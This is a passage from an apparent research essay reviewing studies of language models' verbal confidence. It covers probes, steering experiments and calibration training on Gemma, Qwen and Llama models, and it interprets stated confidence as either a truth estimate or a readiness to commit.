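This conclusion depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of being right and a token-probability confidence of 70%, but the model's own estimate is off by 10 points in a random direction, so it rates half the answers 60% and half 80%. It withdraws those rated 60%. The residual, −10 or +10 points, then predicts every decision but is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran attributes this pattern to the second account, but this model has no separate readiness to commit and is simply acting on a faulty estimate.

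Kumaran's prediction for the first account holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. A model that misjudges a question in one prompt may well misjudge it the same way in the next, so applying a threshold to a noisy estimate could produce at least part of the result.

A reversed analysis in the supplement gives another reason for caution. When Kumaran removed from the token probabilities whatever they shared with the ratings, what remained predicted decisions about as well as the ratings' residual did (0.63 on average, against 0.66). The difference was clearer in predicting correctness, where the token probabilities' residual scored 0.69. The evidence that ratings add little information about correctness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they contain a special signal about behavior.

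Telling the model the penalty for a mistake before asking for its rating could show whether the rating reflects a faulty estimate or a readiness to commit. A higher penalty should lower a readiness to commit but leave an estimate unchanged. In RiskEval, neither ratings nor choices changed much, which fits both accounts. Yamin and colleagues found that small models changed their probabilities when only the costs had changed, which favors the readiness-to-commit account for those models.

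### A decision visible before the question

Kumaran also trained probes on activations from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, recorded just after each model answered and before any prompt about withdrawing. For Gemma 4, one probe scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withdraw, while another scored only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was right. The results for Gemma 3 were almost the same.

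Gemma 4's activations formed two distinct clusters along the direction that predicted its decision. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model went on to withdraw. A graded estimate of correctness would more naturally produce a continuous spread, so the clustering is some of the better evidence for a state of readiness.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less informative, because the decision depends only on the model, while whether an answer is right also depends on facts the model may not know. A probe could read an honest model's estimate perfectly and still predict correctness poorly, as in the example with the 100 answers.

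In both models, the direction that predicted the decision was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicted correctness. This suggests that each model represents the decision and correctness separately, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. A model could store people's heights and weights along perpendicular directions even though taller people tend to weigh more.

Kumaran then tested whether the state behind the ratings could affect decisions. He found the direction that separated high ratings from low ones in Gemma 4, removed the part it shared with token-probability confidence, and steered the model with the remainder. Steering towards low ratings made the model withdraw more answers. Steering towards high ratings had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already kept about 85% of its answers. So something specific to the ratings can influence behavior. Steering along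 the part specific to token probabilities also changed the decisions, so whether the model keeps an answer doesn't depend on the ratings' direction alone.

### Where the rating comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it might compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the model's activations at the line break immediately after the answer. Because a language model processes text from left to right, these activations can't depend on a request for a rating that comes later.

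Steering at the line break changed the rating, but steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the line break worked best in earlier layers, and steering just before the model stated its rating worked best in later ones. This order suggests that the assessment forms next to the answer and then moves to the position where the model is about to state its rating.

The researchers also replaced the activations at the line break of a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question. The model's rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Using activations from another high-confidence answer did not cause this drop. The activations at the line break must therefore carry information about confidence, not just about the answer itself.

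In another test, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's internal representation of its answer, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break only partly restored the rating, so the model probably also produces ratings in other ways. The stored state also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not, so ratings reflect more than the probability of the answer's words.

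These experiments rule out the skeptical view that a model invents a confidence number when asked for one, but they don't establish what the stored assessment is about. In Kumaran's later probes, the same kind of state, read just after the answer, predicted commitment better than correctness.

### Internal signs of correctness

Other researchers have looked for information about correctness that a model has but doesn't report. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. They tested three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular,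 with a cosine below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

The alignment depended on the prompt and on how Miao and Ungar measured it. When they found the directions by subtracting averages instead of training probes, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model started to reason. The reasoning itself therefore could not have changed the activations, though expecting to solve the problem may have. The two cosines also come from different layers, so the drop between them somewhat overstates the change at any one layer.

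Miao and Ungar used the first probe to correct the models' stated confidence, steering it for each question towards the probe's estimate of accuracy. On mathematics problems, this steering reduced the average calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

They steered the model only while it was stating its confidence, and had it solve the problems in a separate run. This keeps the steering from changing the model's answers, but it also keeps the correction from affecting what the model does. Better calibration could therefore come with less belief-action consistency, as with training only a model's reports.

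A probe's better calibration doesn't always mean that the model contains information missing from its stated probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated probabilities of a small forecasting model. The two were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with scores of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points against 9.3. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Since the rankings were about equally good, a conversion table that relabeled 93% as 70% might have achieved much of the same improvement in calibration without looking inside the model.

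In a smaller model, stated confidence and probes differed in how they ranked answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated nearly maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence scored 0.554 at separating right answers from wrong ones, barely above chance, while probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84. Assigning new values to the stated confidence levels could not close that gap, because nearly all the answers had the same level.

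Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as belief-like only if the model uses it. A probe may predict correctness from information the model doesn't use, so a steering experiment that changed the model's choices would be better evidence of use.

### Training a model to report more of what it has

Cacioli also tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report its uncertainty. He had the model answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the confidence it should state. The planned experiment failed because it used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every example taught the model to state high confidence.

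When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the score for its stated confidence on new questions rose to 0.774. Training with the same confidence targets in random order had no such effect. But the trained model only ever stated 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli had not planned this version in advance and describes the result as exploratory.

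*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines what changes inside a model when developers train it to state calibrated confidence. Training reduced Llama 3 8B's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, about 5 points above its accuracy. The change appeared mainly in the late layers, where the model converts its internal state into a number. The model's decisions may draw on the earlier state, so if training leaves that state unchanged, a developer can't assume that the decisions have changed too.

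### Which level does a report belong to?

A simple mapping assigns reports to Smets's credal level and choices to the pignistic level. If Kumaran's interpretation is right, his results would roughly reverse this mapping. Stated confidence would reflect readiness to act more than an estimate of truth, and token probabilities would be a better guide to how the model weighs its evidence. Kumaran doesn't use Smets's terms, so this comparison is an outside interpretation.

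Neither signal fits its new level exactly. Token probabilities for the four options of a trivia question must add up to 1, so they can't leave any belief uncommitted and have the form of betting probabilities even if they track the evidence well. They were also a good guide to the truth mainly when the model had to choose an option without reasoning first. In the reasoning models, they were worse than ratings at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

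A model's readiness to commit to an answer differs from its betting probability because readiness also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose two models both put the probability of a diagnosis at 70%, but one will commit above 50% and the other only above 90%. Smets would give both the same betting probability, and they would behave differently because their utilities differ. If their stated confidence reflected readiness, the first might report 90% and the second 40%, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the patient.

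The timing further complicates the reversal, because the assessment behind a rating forms before the model faces any decision, as a credal belief would. The assessment could be a belief that later guides the decision or an early tendency to stick with the answer, and either would predict what the model does next.

This ambiguity is harder to resolve for reports such as Claude's stated probability that it is conscious. Researchers could measure how well the report predicts the model's willingness to assert the claim, but they couldn't calculate a decision-truth gap without knowing whether the claim is true.
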